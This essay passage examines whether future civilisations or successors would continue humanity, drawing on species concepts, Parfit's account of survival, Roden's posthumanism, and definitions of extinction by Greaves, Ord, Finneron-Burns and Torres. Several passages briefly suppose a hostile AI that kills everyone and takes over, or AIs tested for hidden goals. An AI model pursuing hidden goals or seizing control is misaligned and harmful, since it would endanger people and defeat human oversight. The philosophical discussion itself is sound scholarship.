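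Ćirković's astronomical evidence is that nobody has seen an interstellar empire, although the typical Earth-like planet in our galaxy is about 1.8 billion years older than Earth. He admits that this is not conclusive, since intelligent life may simply be rare. His argument about motives is weaker, because even if most civilisations stayed at home, a single expanding one, or a single faction, would be enough to start Hanson's race. Digital minds would also be subject to selection, even without genes, if they differed in how eagerly they copied themselves. His own earlier paper, *Forecast for the Next Eon*, assumed that civilisations try to maximise their total "observer-moments", the brief stretches of experience that make up conscious lives, which gives them a reason to expand.

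A civilisation confined to the solar system would be much easier to keep stable than one spread across many stars. Light crosses the solar system in hours, so a government could compare copies of its constitution every day and notice a rebellion before it spread.

### Whether values ought to stay fixed

A civilisation that could freeze its values might be wrong to do so. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that keeping today's values would be like the ancient Egyptians forcing theirs on every later society. Every past society has made terrible moral mistakes, and ours probably has too. But Bentham's Bulldog also sees a danger in letting values drift freely, because the ones that last will be those that spread best, and they need not be good or resemble ours.

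The proposed solution is to let values change for good reasons. People would build AIs that take moral arguments seriously and revise their priorities in response, and would gradually hand them the most important decisions. The AIs would first have to show that they had no hidden goals, were good at philosophy and were willing to change their minds. They would also need consistent preferences, which present models lack, and a record of good lower-stakes decisions, such as running a company. People could keep the solar system and a large share of other resources while the AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world guided by a compromise between reasonable moral views would be worth less than a tenth of the best possible world, and that an unguided world would be worth less than a tenth of the compromise world.

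A society can fix a few rules and leave the rest open, so the dilemma is less sharp than it looks. MacAskill recommends this in his 2022 book, and accepts that people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in. He also suggests spending many centuries debating what a good society would be before anyone settles the stars. Hanson replies that an authority strong enough to hold back competition for that long could impose its own values permanently. Bentham's Bulldog considers fixing only the most important values, but says this amounts to the compromise in which people govern nearby space and reflective AIs make the larger decisions elsewhere.

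That compromise would also need one value to stay fixed, since the AIs would have to keep caring about moral arguments for millions of years despite the faults, attackers and competitors that threaten any other stored value. AIs reflecting in different star systems might reach different conclusions, and the proposal includes no way to bring them back into agreement. Even if everything worked, the survivors could accept a good argument at every step and still end up with values that would horrify us.

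### Genomes, values and institutions

The genome is the easiest thing for a civilisation to preserve. A human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, or six billion bits, and under the assumptions in the table, 21 copies would almost certainly preserve it without an error for 250 million years. The evidence about storage is strong, and new circumstances can't make a sequence of letters ambiguous. But the stored genome would keep people the same only if ten million successive generations corrected their children's genomes to match it, which depends on their values.

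Error correction can also protect the stored numbers that encode a digital mind's values, but it does not determine how the mind would act in a world its makers never imagined. Ageing software is the nearest thing to evidence on that question. Hanson's model applies where colonies are independent and their values slow them down, and Shulman's reply applies where the values barely slow them at all.

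Institutions are the hardest to preserve, because they have to keep power as well as information. The US Constitution is less than 250 years old, and amendments have changed it a great deal. The Catholic Church, which Ćirković cites as an example of longevity, has lasted about 2,000 years, and 250 million years is 125,000 times as long. Human history is a poor guide to institutions run by minds that do not die. But nobody has built one, so the case for their stability rests on reasoning about future technology.

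A civilisation could keep any one of these and lose the others. People who lived 100,000 years ago had nearly the same genome as we do but none of our institutions, and a machine successor with no human genes could enforce a constitution that humans wrote.

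## Species, descent and mind as tests of continuation

A civilisation could keep our genome without our institutions, or the reverse, so anyone who asks whether it continues humanity has to say what must have lasted. Biology and philosophy offer four tests, though they were mostly devised for other problems, such as classifying fossils or deciding who wakes up after a brain transplant.

The species test requires the survivors to belong to *Homo sapiens*. The descent test requires an unbroken line of parents and offspring from us to them. The psychological test requires overlapping chains of memory, intention, belief and character between our minds and theirs. The fourth test depends on what each of us is, which might be an animal or a mind, and requires the survivors to be the same basic kind of thing.

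### What counts as one species

Biologists have proposed more than twenty definitions of a species, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species*. Rueda finds that most of them share three elements: common ancestry, similar genomes and the potential to interbreed. Living animals that share one of these usually share all three, but over hundreds of millions of years, or in a genetics laboratory, organisms can arise that share some without the others.

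Under the biological species concept, a species is a group of organisms that can breed with one another and have fertile offspring. This works well for animals alive at the same time, but badly along a line of descent, because nobody can breed with their remote ancestors. We can ask whether they could have done so if they had met, but the answers don't divide a lineage neatly. Suppose people could have children with anyone who lived within a million years of them. We would then be the same species as people 800,000 years from now, and they would be the same species as people 1.6 million years from now, but we would not be the same species as that last group. Some living animals pose the same problem across space. In a "ring species", each population can breed with its neighbours, but populations far apart on the ring cannot breed with each other.

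Under the phylogenetic species concept, a species is a group with a unique ancestry, the smallest branch on the tree of life. Its supporters disagree about gradual change. Some recognise a new species once every member of a population has a new inherited trait, which could happen many times in 250 million years without any split. Followers of the German entomologist Willi Hennig hold that a species ends only when its line divides. By their rule, a human line that never split would still be *Homo sapiens* at the end of the mammal window, even if its members had evolved to look like seals. But if a colony on Mars separated for good, *Homo sapiens* would end and two new species would begin, even if nobody on Earth had changed.

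In 1951 the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson proposed the evolutionary species concept, which defines a species as a lineage that evolves separately from others and has its own role and tendencies. Simpson still allowed palaeontologists to divide a long lineage into successive species. Edward Wiley's 1978 revision did not, so under his version too, a human lineage that never split would remain one species however much it changed.

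The biologist Kevin de Queiroz has tried to unite the competing definitions of species by arguing that every species is a separately evolving lineage, and that interbreeding, ecology and ancestry are only evidence of where one lineage stops and another starts. The encyclopedia objects that biologists need those other criteria to tell a single lineage from a branch containing several, so the disagreement returns. So the species test gives no answer for descendants who changed without splitting until someone chooses a species concept, and sometimes a particular version of it.

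### Ghiselin, Hull and the perfect copy

The definitions also leave open what sort of thing a species is. Gold is a kind, because any atom with 79 protons is gold, wherever it formed. For a long time philosophers thought of species in the same way, as groups whose members share an essence. The biologist Michael Ghiselin rejected this in *A Radical Solution to the Species Problem* (1974), arguing that a species is a single historical individual. On this view, a species' name is a proper name, like "France", and the species has no defining properties. A person is a part of *Homo sapiens*, much as a cell is part of a body, rather than an example of it.

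The philosopher David Hull gave the best-known argument for this view. Species evolve by natural selection, which can make a rare trait common only if parents pass it on. That requires a chain of causes from one generation to the next, so a species must be connected in space and time, like a single animal and unlike the world's gold. Hull also pointed out that evolution makes essences very unlikely, because mutation can remove any trait from some members of a species, and related species or unrelated animals in similar habitats may have the same trait.

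On this view, being human means belonging to a particular lineage. People born without reason, language or morality are still human, while a being that matched a human gene for gene but had no human ancestors would not be *Homo sapiens*. The encyclopedia compares this to a family, where a boy's best friend may look exactly like him and still not be his brother. Hull concluded that if wild turkeys gave rise to birds genetically identical to the dodo, biologists who define species by genealogy would have to count the new birds and the dodo as two species. The TalkOrigins Archive's *Evolution and Philosophy* concludes that if every human died next year, humans could never arise again.

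Evolving Thoughts' *What is an individual* objects to Hull's argument on the grounds that "individual" often means something whose parts work together, as a football team's do, and a species doesn't seem to work this way. But Hull's argument requires only that a species have a connected history, so this objection is mostly about the word. The philosopher Michael Devitt argues that ancestry can't explain why zebras have stripes, so a species must also have an inner nature. By that standard, a perfect copy might count as a member of the species. The usual reply is that the mechanism that makes stripes also occurs in cats and is missing in some zebras, so having it isn't what makes an animal a zebra.

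Another philosopher, Philip Kitcher, considered a real lizard species that biologists believed had arisen when two other species interbred. If it died out and the same two species later produced indistinguishable lizards, Kitcher saw no biological purpose in naming a new species. Judith Crane pointed out that even if evolution requires an unbroken chain of descent, as Hull argued, it doesn't follow that a species must always have one, just as a car that can run on petrol need not have any in its tank.

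Hull and Ghiselin's account fits how biologists classify animals by ancestry, and its critics mainly show that biologists could have classified them differently. Chance will never reproduce three billion letters of DNA, so the perfect copy is a thought experiment, although people or machines could reproduce that sequence on purpose.

### Humans regrown after a gap

Suppose the last human dies, and a thousand years later machines use stored DNA to make new humans. Under the biological species concept, they would be *Homo sapiens*, because they could have had children with us. On Hull's view, the answer depends on whether a stored genome can continue the lineage.

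In *A Pragmatic Approach to the Possibility of De-Extinction*, Slater and Clatterbuck look for a condition that would rule out a species returning after extinction. One candidate, that some physical material must pass from the old population to the new, is too strict, because even in ordinary reproduction no DNA molecule lasts through many generations. A weaker condition, that a series of copying events must link the two populations, would usually allow species to return, since the new DNA is a copy of the old. Long gaps also occur without any technology. Some desert plants survive for years as seeds until a wet winter, and in 2012 researchers grew fertile plants from fruit tissue that had lain in Siberian permafrost for 30,000 years. If disease destroyed every potato plant and people regrew potatoes from a seed bank a thousand years later, the new plants would surely still be potatoes.

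Unlike a DNA sequence in a computer, though, the seeds and fruit tissue were alive. Frozen human embryos would be a closer parallel. In 2025 a boy was born in Ohio from an embryo that had been frozen for more than thirty years, and nobody doubts that he is human. A civilisation that stored embryos might never count as biologically extinct. If it stored only sequences, the machines would have to build cells around the synthetic DNA and replace everything else a mother's body supplies, including her microbes. Slater and Clatterbuck doubt that such differences decide species membership, since an elephant raised in a zoo behaves oddly but is still an elephant.

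If engineers made new people from a complete record of the human genome, the case for calling them *Homo sapiens* would be strong. If a tenth of the record were missing and the engineers guessed the missing part, it is unclear whether the new people would continue the old lineage, and there is no exact percentage at which they would stop doing so.

### Descent, and Roden's wider version of it

The descent test does not require us to decide where one species ends and another begins. Each child closely resembles its parents, so ten million generations can lead from us to something unrecognisable without a break at any point. The test also explains why Stapledon counts the beasts of Neptune as part of human history. But many people would find it strange to say that humanity had survived if its only descendants were grazing animals.

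Ordinary descent also leaves out uploads and machines. The philosopher David Roden proposed a wider version of descent, which he developed into the book *Posthuman Life* (2014). In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2013) argues that becoming human was never purely biological. Dairy farming, for example, favoured genes that let adults digest milk, so people's tools changed their descendants' bodies. He calls the whole network of people, domestic animals, languages, cities and machines the "Wide Human". Anything that depends on the network and contributes to it, such as a toothbrush, is part of it. Members of *Homo sapiens* are also "narrowly" human.

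Roden then defines a wide human descendant as anything that results from a technical process caused by some part of the network or by another wide human descendant. An AI built by engineers would qualify, as would an AI designed by that AI, and so on for any number of steps. Uploads and uplifted chimpanzees would qualify too. Descendants who evolved without any technology might not, though few human parents have ever raised children without tools.

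Wide descent is far too broad a test of continuation, because an AI that exterminated humanity would be as much a wide descendant as one we had lovingly raised. Roden doesn't use it as such a test, but to describe how something could descend from us and stop being human. In his account, a wide descendant becomes posthuman through disconnection, when technical change allows it to act outside the network. Posthumans in his sense can therefore be machines, and they need not be better than us, or even cleverer.

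*Disconnection at the Limit* (Roden, 2018) holds that only agents can disconnect. Otherwise every shipwreck and discarded phone would be posthuman, since humans no longer use them. The agent must also become independent through a technological change in its powers, which presumably excludes pigs that escape from a farm.

Disconnection settles less than it seems to, because it depends on what a being relies on and hardly at all on what it is like. Today's AI systems are part of the Wide Human because they need people to build, repair and power them. If one of them acquired its own mines and power stations, it could become posthuman without any change to its goals or memories. If machines instead took over one job after another inside the network until no people were left, no part of it would have broken away. The network would have replaced its parts, as a body replaces its cells, and it is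 unclear whether it would still be human under Roden's definition.

By 2018 Roden himself accepted that the thesis provides no criteria for recognising a disconnection when it happens. He imagines a "hyperplastic" agent that can make arbitrarily fine changes to its own structure. If nobody can work out beliefs and desires from physical facts, such an agent could never predict how changing its structure would affect its own, so it would have no use for those concepts. We might not recognise it as an agent. The psychological test would also be hard to apply to such an heir, since it might have no memories or intentions in our sense.

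### Parfit on what survival involves

The philosopher Derek Parfit set out the most influential version of the psychological test in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He began with direct psychological connections, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. Someone is strongly connected to a past self if the number of these connections is at least half the number that nearly every actual person has from one day to the next. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of ninety may remember almost nothing of being five, so she is barely connected to that child, but she is continuous with her through the days in between.

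Parfit defined Relation R as psychological connectedness or continuity, or both, with the right kind of cause. He thought any cause would do, so a scanned copy of a brain could stand in Relation R to the person scanned. He used a case of fission to argue that Relation R is what matters in survival. Most people suppose that it is being the same person.

In a thought experiment discussed by Derek Parfit, surgeons divide a person's brain and transplant each half into a different body. Both people who wake up have the original person's memories and character. They cannot both be the original person, because they are two people, and neither has a better claim. Yet if only one transplant had worked, most of us would say that the patient had survived. Parfit thought it absurd that a second success should turn survival into death. He concluded that the patient's relation to each new person contains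 everything worth having in ordinary survival, even though neither of them is strictly the patient.

Parfit's spectrum cases are about degree. In one, surgeons could replace any proportion of a person's cells so that the result resembled the actress Greta Garbo. At one end of the range they change almost nothing, and at the other they destroy the person and build a replica of Garbo at thirty. The original person stops existing somewhere in between, but it is hard to believe that a few cells make the difference between life and death. Parfit concluded that in the middle cases the question "Will it be me?" has no deep answer. Someone could know every fact about the cells and memories and still not know what to call the result, because there is no further fact to know.

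The range from us to our remotest descendants looks like this, except that Parfit's surgeons choose only one operation, while descendants would go through all the intermediate stages in turn. The last operation in Parfit's range leaves nothing linking the replica to the patient. Our descendants could also lose every direct connection to us, but with the chain still unbroken, so it matters whether connectedness counts for more than continuity, as Parfit thought.

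### Links between people who die

A civilisation outlives all its members, and what they pass to one another differs from what a person carries from one day to the next. A pupil can learn everything a teacher knows about a war without remembering fighting in it. People also learn from many others, so no chain runs from one mind to one later mind. If Relation R is taken strictly, hardly any child stands in it to a parent. The test can apply to a civilisation only if the links are the languages, knowledge, laws and unfinished projects of the whole population.

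Parfit compared persons to nations and clubs, so it is fairly natural to extend his view to civilisations. Suppose each generation keeps 99% of what the last one knew, valued and was trying to do. After 69 generations, or about 1,700 years, half would be left. At 99.99%, losing half would take about 170,000 years. To keep half for 250 million years, a civilisation could lose no more than one part in 14 million per generation, which is within a factor of six of the error rate for human DNA. But even at 99%, every generation would be strongly connected to the next. Continuity would last as long as the teaching continued from one generation to another, so a civilisation could be fully continuous with ours and share nothing with it.

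Records let the chain skip generations. Work on Cologne Cathedral stopped in the sixteenth century and resumed in 1842. The builders followed a surviving medieval drawing for the great west front and finished the cathedral in 1880, carrying out the intention of people who had died centuries earlier.

Parfit imagines a club that stops meeting. Years later, some of its members form a club with the same name and rules. He thought that unless the original club had a rule about how it could reconvene, there was no further fact about whether this was the same club or a new one just like it. The same could be true of people grown from stored DNA after a gap in human existence, who learned our history from an archive. But a civilisation that expected to die out could adopt such a rule by storing its DNA and libraries together and stating that the people raised from them would be its continuation.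 That would give those people a better claim to continue it than if someone had rediscovered the same archive by accident.

### What we ourselves are

Parfit's argument leaves out what sort of thing is surviving, and Sauchelli starts with that question in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*. Writers on existential risk warn that AI may kill "us" but seldom state what "we" are. Sauchelli argues that the answer affects what would count as our extinction.

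According to animalism, each of us is a human organism. Some animalists think we must be living organisms and so cease to exist at death, while others think a corpse is still one of us. According to the psychological approach, we are minds or selves. An unconscious body that machines keep alive seems to be an organism whose mind has gone. If surgeons moved a brain into a new body, many people would say the person had moved with it. Both examples suggest that the mind and the organism are different things, and that we identify with the mind. Supporters of this approach disagree about which mental states are essential, how many must persist, and whether they must form something like a life story.

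Anyone who worries about AI needs a definition of "us" that includes some of our descendants but excludes dangerous AIs. Sauchelli suspects that at least some participants in the debate would not call it our extinction if environmental damage turned our descendants into a new species that still spoke some of our languages and enjoyed our art. Sauchelli therefore defines a property, H, which belongs to any member of *Homo sapiens* and to any other kind of biological organism properly related to our species. The relation could be ancestry, perhaps together with traits such as tool use, language and social life. It could also include being a "cultural successor", able to appreciate and develop what we made.

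H includes the new species and excludes every machine without living tissue. It suits animalists who give up the idea that we are essentially *Homo sapiens*, though Sauchelli wonders whether such an open-ended property could define what we are. Suppose we could survive only by replacing everything except our upper brains with artificial parts, and could later return to living bodies. These animalists would have to accept the uncomfortable conclusion that the operation would make us extinct even if it succeeded.

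H fits the psychological approach less well. If we are minds that could move to a computer, we could stop satisfying H and still exist. People who hope to upload themselves therefore cannot also use H to define whose extinction they fear. Some supporters of the approach believe that a mind like ours needs a living nervous system, and they could amend H to say so. On their view, the only AI that could be one of us is a hybrid with the right living tissue. On a functionalist view, where a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, a conscious AI with the right mental continuity might also count. In that case, if a pandemic killed every *Homo sapiens* but such AIs survived, some of us would still exist.

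The psychological approach also implies dangers that a biological approach does not. If our survival depends on memory, an event that erased everyone's memories could end us all without killing anybody.

Neither approach excludes AIs because they are dangerous. H excludes a gentle upload of a human mind as well as a murderous AI, and it includes engineered descendants who mean to exterminate the rest of us. Functionalists would include a murderous AI if it had the right kind of mind, though Sauchelli recognises that this outcome could still be a catastrophe. Whether something is one of us is a separate question from whether it threatens us, and one definition is unlikely to answer both.

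Sauchelli takes no side between the two approaches, but doubts that any AI, at least of the current variety, is one of us, because it is not yet clear that the laws of nature allow digital systems to have consciousness of our kind. An AI might still deserve moral consideration, as some animals do. The doubt is reasonable because there is no accepted test for consciousness, but without one it is also hard to rule machines out. If the doubt is justified, it also excludes uploads, even those that technically satisfy Relation R.

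### Seven cases

The table applies the four tests to the possible survivors. "Wide" means descent only in Roden's sense. The last column lists separate answers for animalists who adopt H and for people who think we are minds.

| Survivors | Species | Descent | Psychological continuity | Same kind of thing as us |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descendants after 250 Myr of evolution | No, unless only a split can end a species | Yes | Perhaps an unbroken chain, with almost nothing kept | Animal: if they keep enough of our traits. Mind: if they still have minds like ours |
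| A species engineered in a few generations | No, if they can't breed with us | Yes | Yes, through upbringing | Animal: yes. Mind: yes |
| Uploads | No | Wide | Yes, for the people scanned | Animal: no. Mind: if conscious |
| AIs trained on human culture | No | Wide | Knowledge and habits, but nobody's life | Animal: no. Mind: if conscious |
| Uplifted chimpanzees | No | Wide | Through teaching | Animal: if H includes cultural successors. Mind: yes |
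| A species evolved after us | No | No | None, unless they learn from our records | Animal: no. Mind: if likeness is enough |
| Humans regrown from stored DNA | Yes by interbreeding, disputed by ancestry | Yes, if copying from a record counts | Broken, unless something teaches them | Animal: yes. Mind: yes |

The engineered species is the clearest case against relying on species membership. Ten chromosome exchanges could stop a population interbreeding with us while its members kept our genes, languages and family photographs. They would fail the interbreeding test but easily pass the others. Descendants after 250 million years, however, might still count as *Homo sapiens* under Hennig's rule. The species test can therefore exclude people who are nearly the same as us while including creatures we wouldn't recognise.

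Uploads and regrown humans get almost opposite results on these tests. An upload might remember its childhood but have no genes, while a regrown human would have our genes but no memory of us. A civilisation could produce both from the same person, using a brain scan and a blood sample. An animalist would regard the regrown human as one of us and the upload as a recording. Someone who thought we were minds would regard the upload as that person's survivor and the regrown human as a new person, much like an identical twin born late. They might agree on all the facts of the case and still disagree in this way.

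AIs trained on human culture and uplifted chimpanzees do about equally well on descent, since people would have caused both to exist and neither would have human parents. The chimpanzees do better on kind, because few people doubt that a chimpanzee is conscious. The two differ less on continuity than one might expect, because both would learn from us and neither would inherit anyone's memories. An AI might know far more of our literature than a chimpanzee could, but the chimpanzees could grow up among people and adopt customs that nobody had written down.

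The test of kind gives an odd result for the species that evolved after us. If we are minds, and any sufficiently similar mind is one of us, then clever descendants of crows would count even if they never learned that we had existed. This makes sense as an answer to "What are we?", but such beings would resemble us without continuing anything. A stricter version that also required continuity with earlier minds would exclude them unless they found our records, and even reading those might not be enough. Nobody could read Egyptian hieroglyphs for about 1,400 years, until Jean-François Champollion deciphered them in 1822. Egyptologists have since recovered a great deal of what ancient Egyptians believed, but nobody supposes that this knowledge makes them ancient Egyptians.

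## What "humanity" and "extinction" mean

Few people who write about human extinction choose openly between the tests of species, descent and mind. Most define "humanity" in a sentence and move on to the risks, though that definition can determine whether a world of uploads or machines counts as survival. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2025) describes the confusion this can cause. Two people may both say we must avoid human extinction, although one wants to preserve *Homo sapiens* and the other would welcome its replacement by a species they consider superior.

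Definitions vary even among people who study the same dangers. *Human extinction*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, where many of them write, defines extinction as the destruction of all members of *Homo sapiens*. IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* quotes a similar line from CSER's website, which describes an existential risk as one that "threatens the existence of our entire species". *Extinction of the human species*, a review in the journal *Cambridge Prisms: Extinction*, describes what is at risk as "Earth-originating intelligent life". If everyone alive became an upload and nobody had a biological child again, that would be extinction under the first two wordings but not under the review's.

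### From the human species to life that began on Earth

The phrase in the review comes from Nick Bostrom, who used it in 2013 to define humanity. He saw no reason to suppose that the biologists' idea of a species "tracks what we have reason to value", as quoted in *‘Humanity’* by the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns. He thought that if our descendants changed until they could no longer have children with people like us, this need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable, depending on what they became. This is a good argument against defining humanity by interbreeding, since a few chromosome exchanges could remove that ability and leave everything else about people the same. But it doesn't show that we should value intelligence and an origin on Earth instead. The phrase also leaves open how intelligent a being has to be. If chimpanzees qualify, "humanity" could outlast every human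 without anyone acting to bring that about.

Toby Ord defines humanity widely in *The Precipice* (2020). He gives humanity a special place because humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. If we "somehow give rise to new kinds of moral agents", he adds, the word should cover them too. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours, meaning that their interests count for at least as much. They say such descendants could belong to another species or not be biological at all. Both definitions require some connection with us and either certain abilities or a certain moral standing.

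Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, begins with Candidate Definition 1.1, which equates existential catastrophe with the extinction of the human species. One fault is that humans are bound to die out eventually, if only when the universe no longer has usable energy to support life. If they lasted as long as physics allowed, their extinction would not be a catastrophe in any sense that could guide a decision. Greaves therefore adds the word "premature" to the definition.

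She also objects to the word "species". *Homo sapiens* might evolve into something else, or it might lose its place as the dominant species on Earth to beings that we made or that arose by mutation in a competing species. Greaves thinks neither event would necessarily be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the successors have the two properties that make humans special. One is sentience, since humans have a greater capacity for well-being than most animals. The other is intelligence, which has allowed us to develop technology and gives us a realistic chance of living beyond Earth.

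That suggests "intelligent and sentient life on Earth", but Greaves rejects this as well. If Earth became uninhabitable while people, or successors like them in the relevant ways, lived well on other planets, the emptying of Earth would not be a catastrophe. But a civilisation of unrelated aliens would not make up for the loss of everyone here. Candidate Definition 1.2 covers both cases by defining existential catastrophe as "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

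At the end of the habitability window, whether extinction is "premature" depends on whether people could have lived anywhere else. If the last people died when Earth became too hot for them, but could have moved into sealed habitats or left the planet, they died far too early, because the smallest stars will shine for trillions of years. If they had nowhere else to live, their deaths were not premature. People who disagreed about the engineering could therefore disagree about whether a catastrophe had happened.

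In a footnote, Greaves says that what matters, a little more fundamentally, is that large numbers of beings with high welfare exist throughout the long future. On this view, if an AI that felt nothing took over and every human died, this would not be an existential catastrophe if the AI went on to create large numbers of beings who lived well. The robots that Lavazza and Vilaça hoped might restart life and steer it towards consciousness would be an example. Candidate Definition 1.2 seems to give a different result, at least until the new beings appeared, because nothing intelligent and sentient would be left.

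Greaves's definition is therefore a better guide to what would be terrible to lose than to whether humanity has continued. She says it misses catastrophes without extinction, such as a nuclear war that leaves a small population living at subsistence level for ever, or a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world. She goes on to define existential catastrophe by how much value an event destroys, so in her final account the end of *Homo sapiens* is neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe.

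### Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing

Finneron-Burns begins with the dictionary meaning of "humanity", all living human beings taken together. On this definition, humanity ends when the last person dies, just as the dodo species ended when the last dodo died. Under the *extinction* entry in the glossary of IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity, a species is likewise extinct once all its individuals have died. Finneron-Burns thinks the dictionary definition is clear but does not capture what most people care about, and she gives three cases to show why.

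In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but cannot rebuild the population. Someone who only adds up happiness would say a few happy lives are better than none, but Finneron-Burns suspects most of us would ask what the point was and feel that humanity was over. Even Bostrom, whose definition is much wider, calls it an existential catastrophe if a small population ekes out a miserable existence.

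Two people would not stay in that position for long. By the formula for small populations, they would lose a quarter of their genetic variety in a single generation. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) notes estimates of the smallest population that could last, ranging from 150 to 40,000 people. The case is a better test if a few thousand people survive and never recover. Conservation biologists use the term "functionally extinct" for something similar. Under the IPBES entry, it may apply to a species whose numbers are too low for it to have any functional importance, even though some individuals are alive.

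In the Stupid Virus thought experiment, an infection removes everyone's ability to reason. The survivors are still *Homo sapiens*, but they have no complex language, art or science. In Hell on Earth, people keep their abilities but all live wretched lives, perhaps because the climate has collapsed or a repressive government rules the world. Finneron-Burns thinks humanity has ended in both cases. She concludes that we should define humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing.

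Unlike Bostrom and Ord, Finneron-Burns treats human bodies as essential. She imagines that everyone has uploaded into robots that make discoveries, enjoy culture and feel emotions. They do not get diseases or feel physical pain, and they may have far more leisure than we do. On the wide definitions, humanity could be doing better than ever, but she holds that a future with these uploads and no humans is no better than human extinction.

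She accepts that anyone who takes this view has to explain what is special about human bodies. Drawing on Bernard Williams's work on human prejudice, she suggests that it may matter to us that our own species does these things, because we feel kinship with it, even if it makes no difference to the universe. Sauchelli objects that this feeling of kinship needs a reason behind it. The objection is serious, because feelings of kinship do not reliably match the boundaries of the species. A woman whose husband had uploaded his mind might feel much closer to him than to a living stranger in another star system, and people have often denied kinship to other humans because of their race or religion.

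Her treatment of flourishing also has an odd consequence. If a world government made every life wretched for a century and then fell, humanity would have gone extinct and come back, even though the people living after the fall were the children and grandchildren of those who had suffered. Finneron-Burns asks whether another philosopher, Johann Frick, regards flourishing as part of what humanity is or only as part of what makes it valuable, and the same question applies to her own definition. It seems more natural to say that humanity survives Hell on Earth but loses most of what made its survival worth wanting.

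Frick describes a case that is hard for all these definitions. He imagines successive generations of humans that never meet, each starting from scratch and unaware that any came before it. The species survives, but Frick thinks "a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost". Something other than humans would have to raise the children, since infants need years of care and would learn a language from any human who provided it. Each generation could still develop a culture, as deaf children in Nicaragua did when new schools brought them together from the late 1970s and they created their own sign language. But none would get as far as writing and science, which took people thousands of generations to develop.

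Members of each generation would have human bodies and the ability to reason, and they might have some culture and happy lives. They therefore seem to count as humanity under Finneron-Burns's definition, unless "culture" has to include something inherited. They would be intelligent, sentient, capable of moral choice and native to Earth, so they satisfy the wide definitions too. They lack psychological continuity with the people before them, but none of the definitions includes this.

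### Kinds of extinction

"Extinction" also has several meanings. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, uses "terminal extinction" for the permanent disappearance of *Homo sapiens*. "Final extinction" is terminal extinction with no successors. "Normative extinction" happens when we have successors but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

Torres has not always used these words the same way. In the Daily Nous discussion *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, "terminal extinction" also requires that we leave no successors, which makes it almost the same as final extinction. Torres also mentions phyletic extinction there, in which *Homo sapiens* becomes a new posthuman species. Palaeontologists use the same term for any species that gradually changes into another, and Recently Extinct Species' *Defining Extinction* calls the line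 between the two species largely arbitrary.

The Futures Podcast interview *Human Extinction w/ Dr. Émile P. Torres & Prof. Steve Fuller* also covers premature extinction, the idea that Greaves builds into her definition. A single process can be more than one kind of extinction. If our descendants gradually became another species and *Homo sapiens* never returned, the extinction would be both phyletic and terminal, but it would not be final as long as those descendants lived.

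Torres also separates the process of "Going Extinct" from the state of "Being Extinct". A pandemic that killed everyone would cause mass death and leave a world without people. In gradual phyletic extinction, the species would end without any unusual deaths, and nobody could identify the last human. Judging by how long mammal species usually last, this could happen many times before the continents merge.

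Terminal extinction is therefore very likely before Earth becomes uninhabitable, unless people deliberately preserve the species. It has to be permanent, so the death of the last human may not be enough. If machines kept our DNA and could grow people from it, *Homo sapiens* might return, and whether the extinction was terminal would depend on whether anybody ever used the DNA record. In the paper on superintelligence, Torres gives a minimal definition that doesn't require permanence. It counts humans as extinct if they existed at one time and none exist at some later time. By that definition, if people were regrown after a thousand years, the species would have gone extinct and returned.

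The end of the habitability window matters most for final extinction. If people died out next year, another technological species might evolve on Earth in the next several hundred million years, so nobody could yet call the extinction final. Once Earth could no longer support animals, the only possible successors would be those that had already left, or machines that could survive on a hot planet. If there were none, the end of the window would make our terminal extinction final, perhaps hundreds of millions of years after the last human died.

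Normative extinction depends on what successors ought to be like, so astronomy matters less to it. Unconscious machines might run a thriving industry on an Earth without animals. Torres argues that many transhumanists, who want to use technology to go beyond human nature, would consider this no better than having no successors, because they think nothing has value without consciousness. The same people could regard terminal extinction as progress if the successors were conscious and better off than we are.

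### Three cases

The table applies the definitions to three futures: humans gradually evolve into another species, a hostile AI kills everyone and takes over, or a species evolves after we are gone.

| What "humanity" means | Gradual evolution | Hostile AI | Species that evolves after us |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members of *Homo sapiens* | Ends, unless only a split can end a species | Ends | Ends |
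| Finneron-Burns: human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing | Continues while the bodies still count as human | Ends | Ends |
| Ord: humans and any moral agents we give rise to | Continues if they can act on moral reasons | Continues if the AI can act on moral reasons | Ends |
| Greaves and MacAskill: humans and descendants of comparable moral status | Continues if their status is comparable | Continues if the AI is a descendant with that status | Ends |
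| Bostrom: Earth-originating intelligent life | Continues if they stay intelligent | Continues if the AI counts as life | Continues after a gap |
| Greaves: Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life | Continues if they stay intelligent and sentient | Continues if the AI is sentient | Continues after a gap |

The wide definitions agree most closely on gradual evolution, where they would accept descendants with unfamiliar bodies as long as they kept minds like ours. Stapledon's Neptune is a harder case, because humanity's descendants there are only beasts for about three hundred million years. If those animals were too simple to count as intelligent, humanity would have gone extinct on Torres's minimal definition and reappeared with the Tenth Men. If extinction has to be permanent, humanity would not have gone extinct during that period.

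Finneron-Burns's position on gradual evolution depends on how much "human" covers. She points out that scientists apply the word to the whole genus *Homo*, and she restricts it to *Homo sapiens* only because the other species are long extinct. That reason would disappear if our descendants formed a new species of *Homo*. After 250 million years, however, biologists would very probably put them in another genus. Finneron-Burns also thinks evolution would probably give a new species greater abilities than ours. But evolution does not tend to increase abilities, and human descendants could lose some of their intelligence if it stopped helping them have children.

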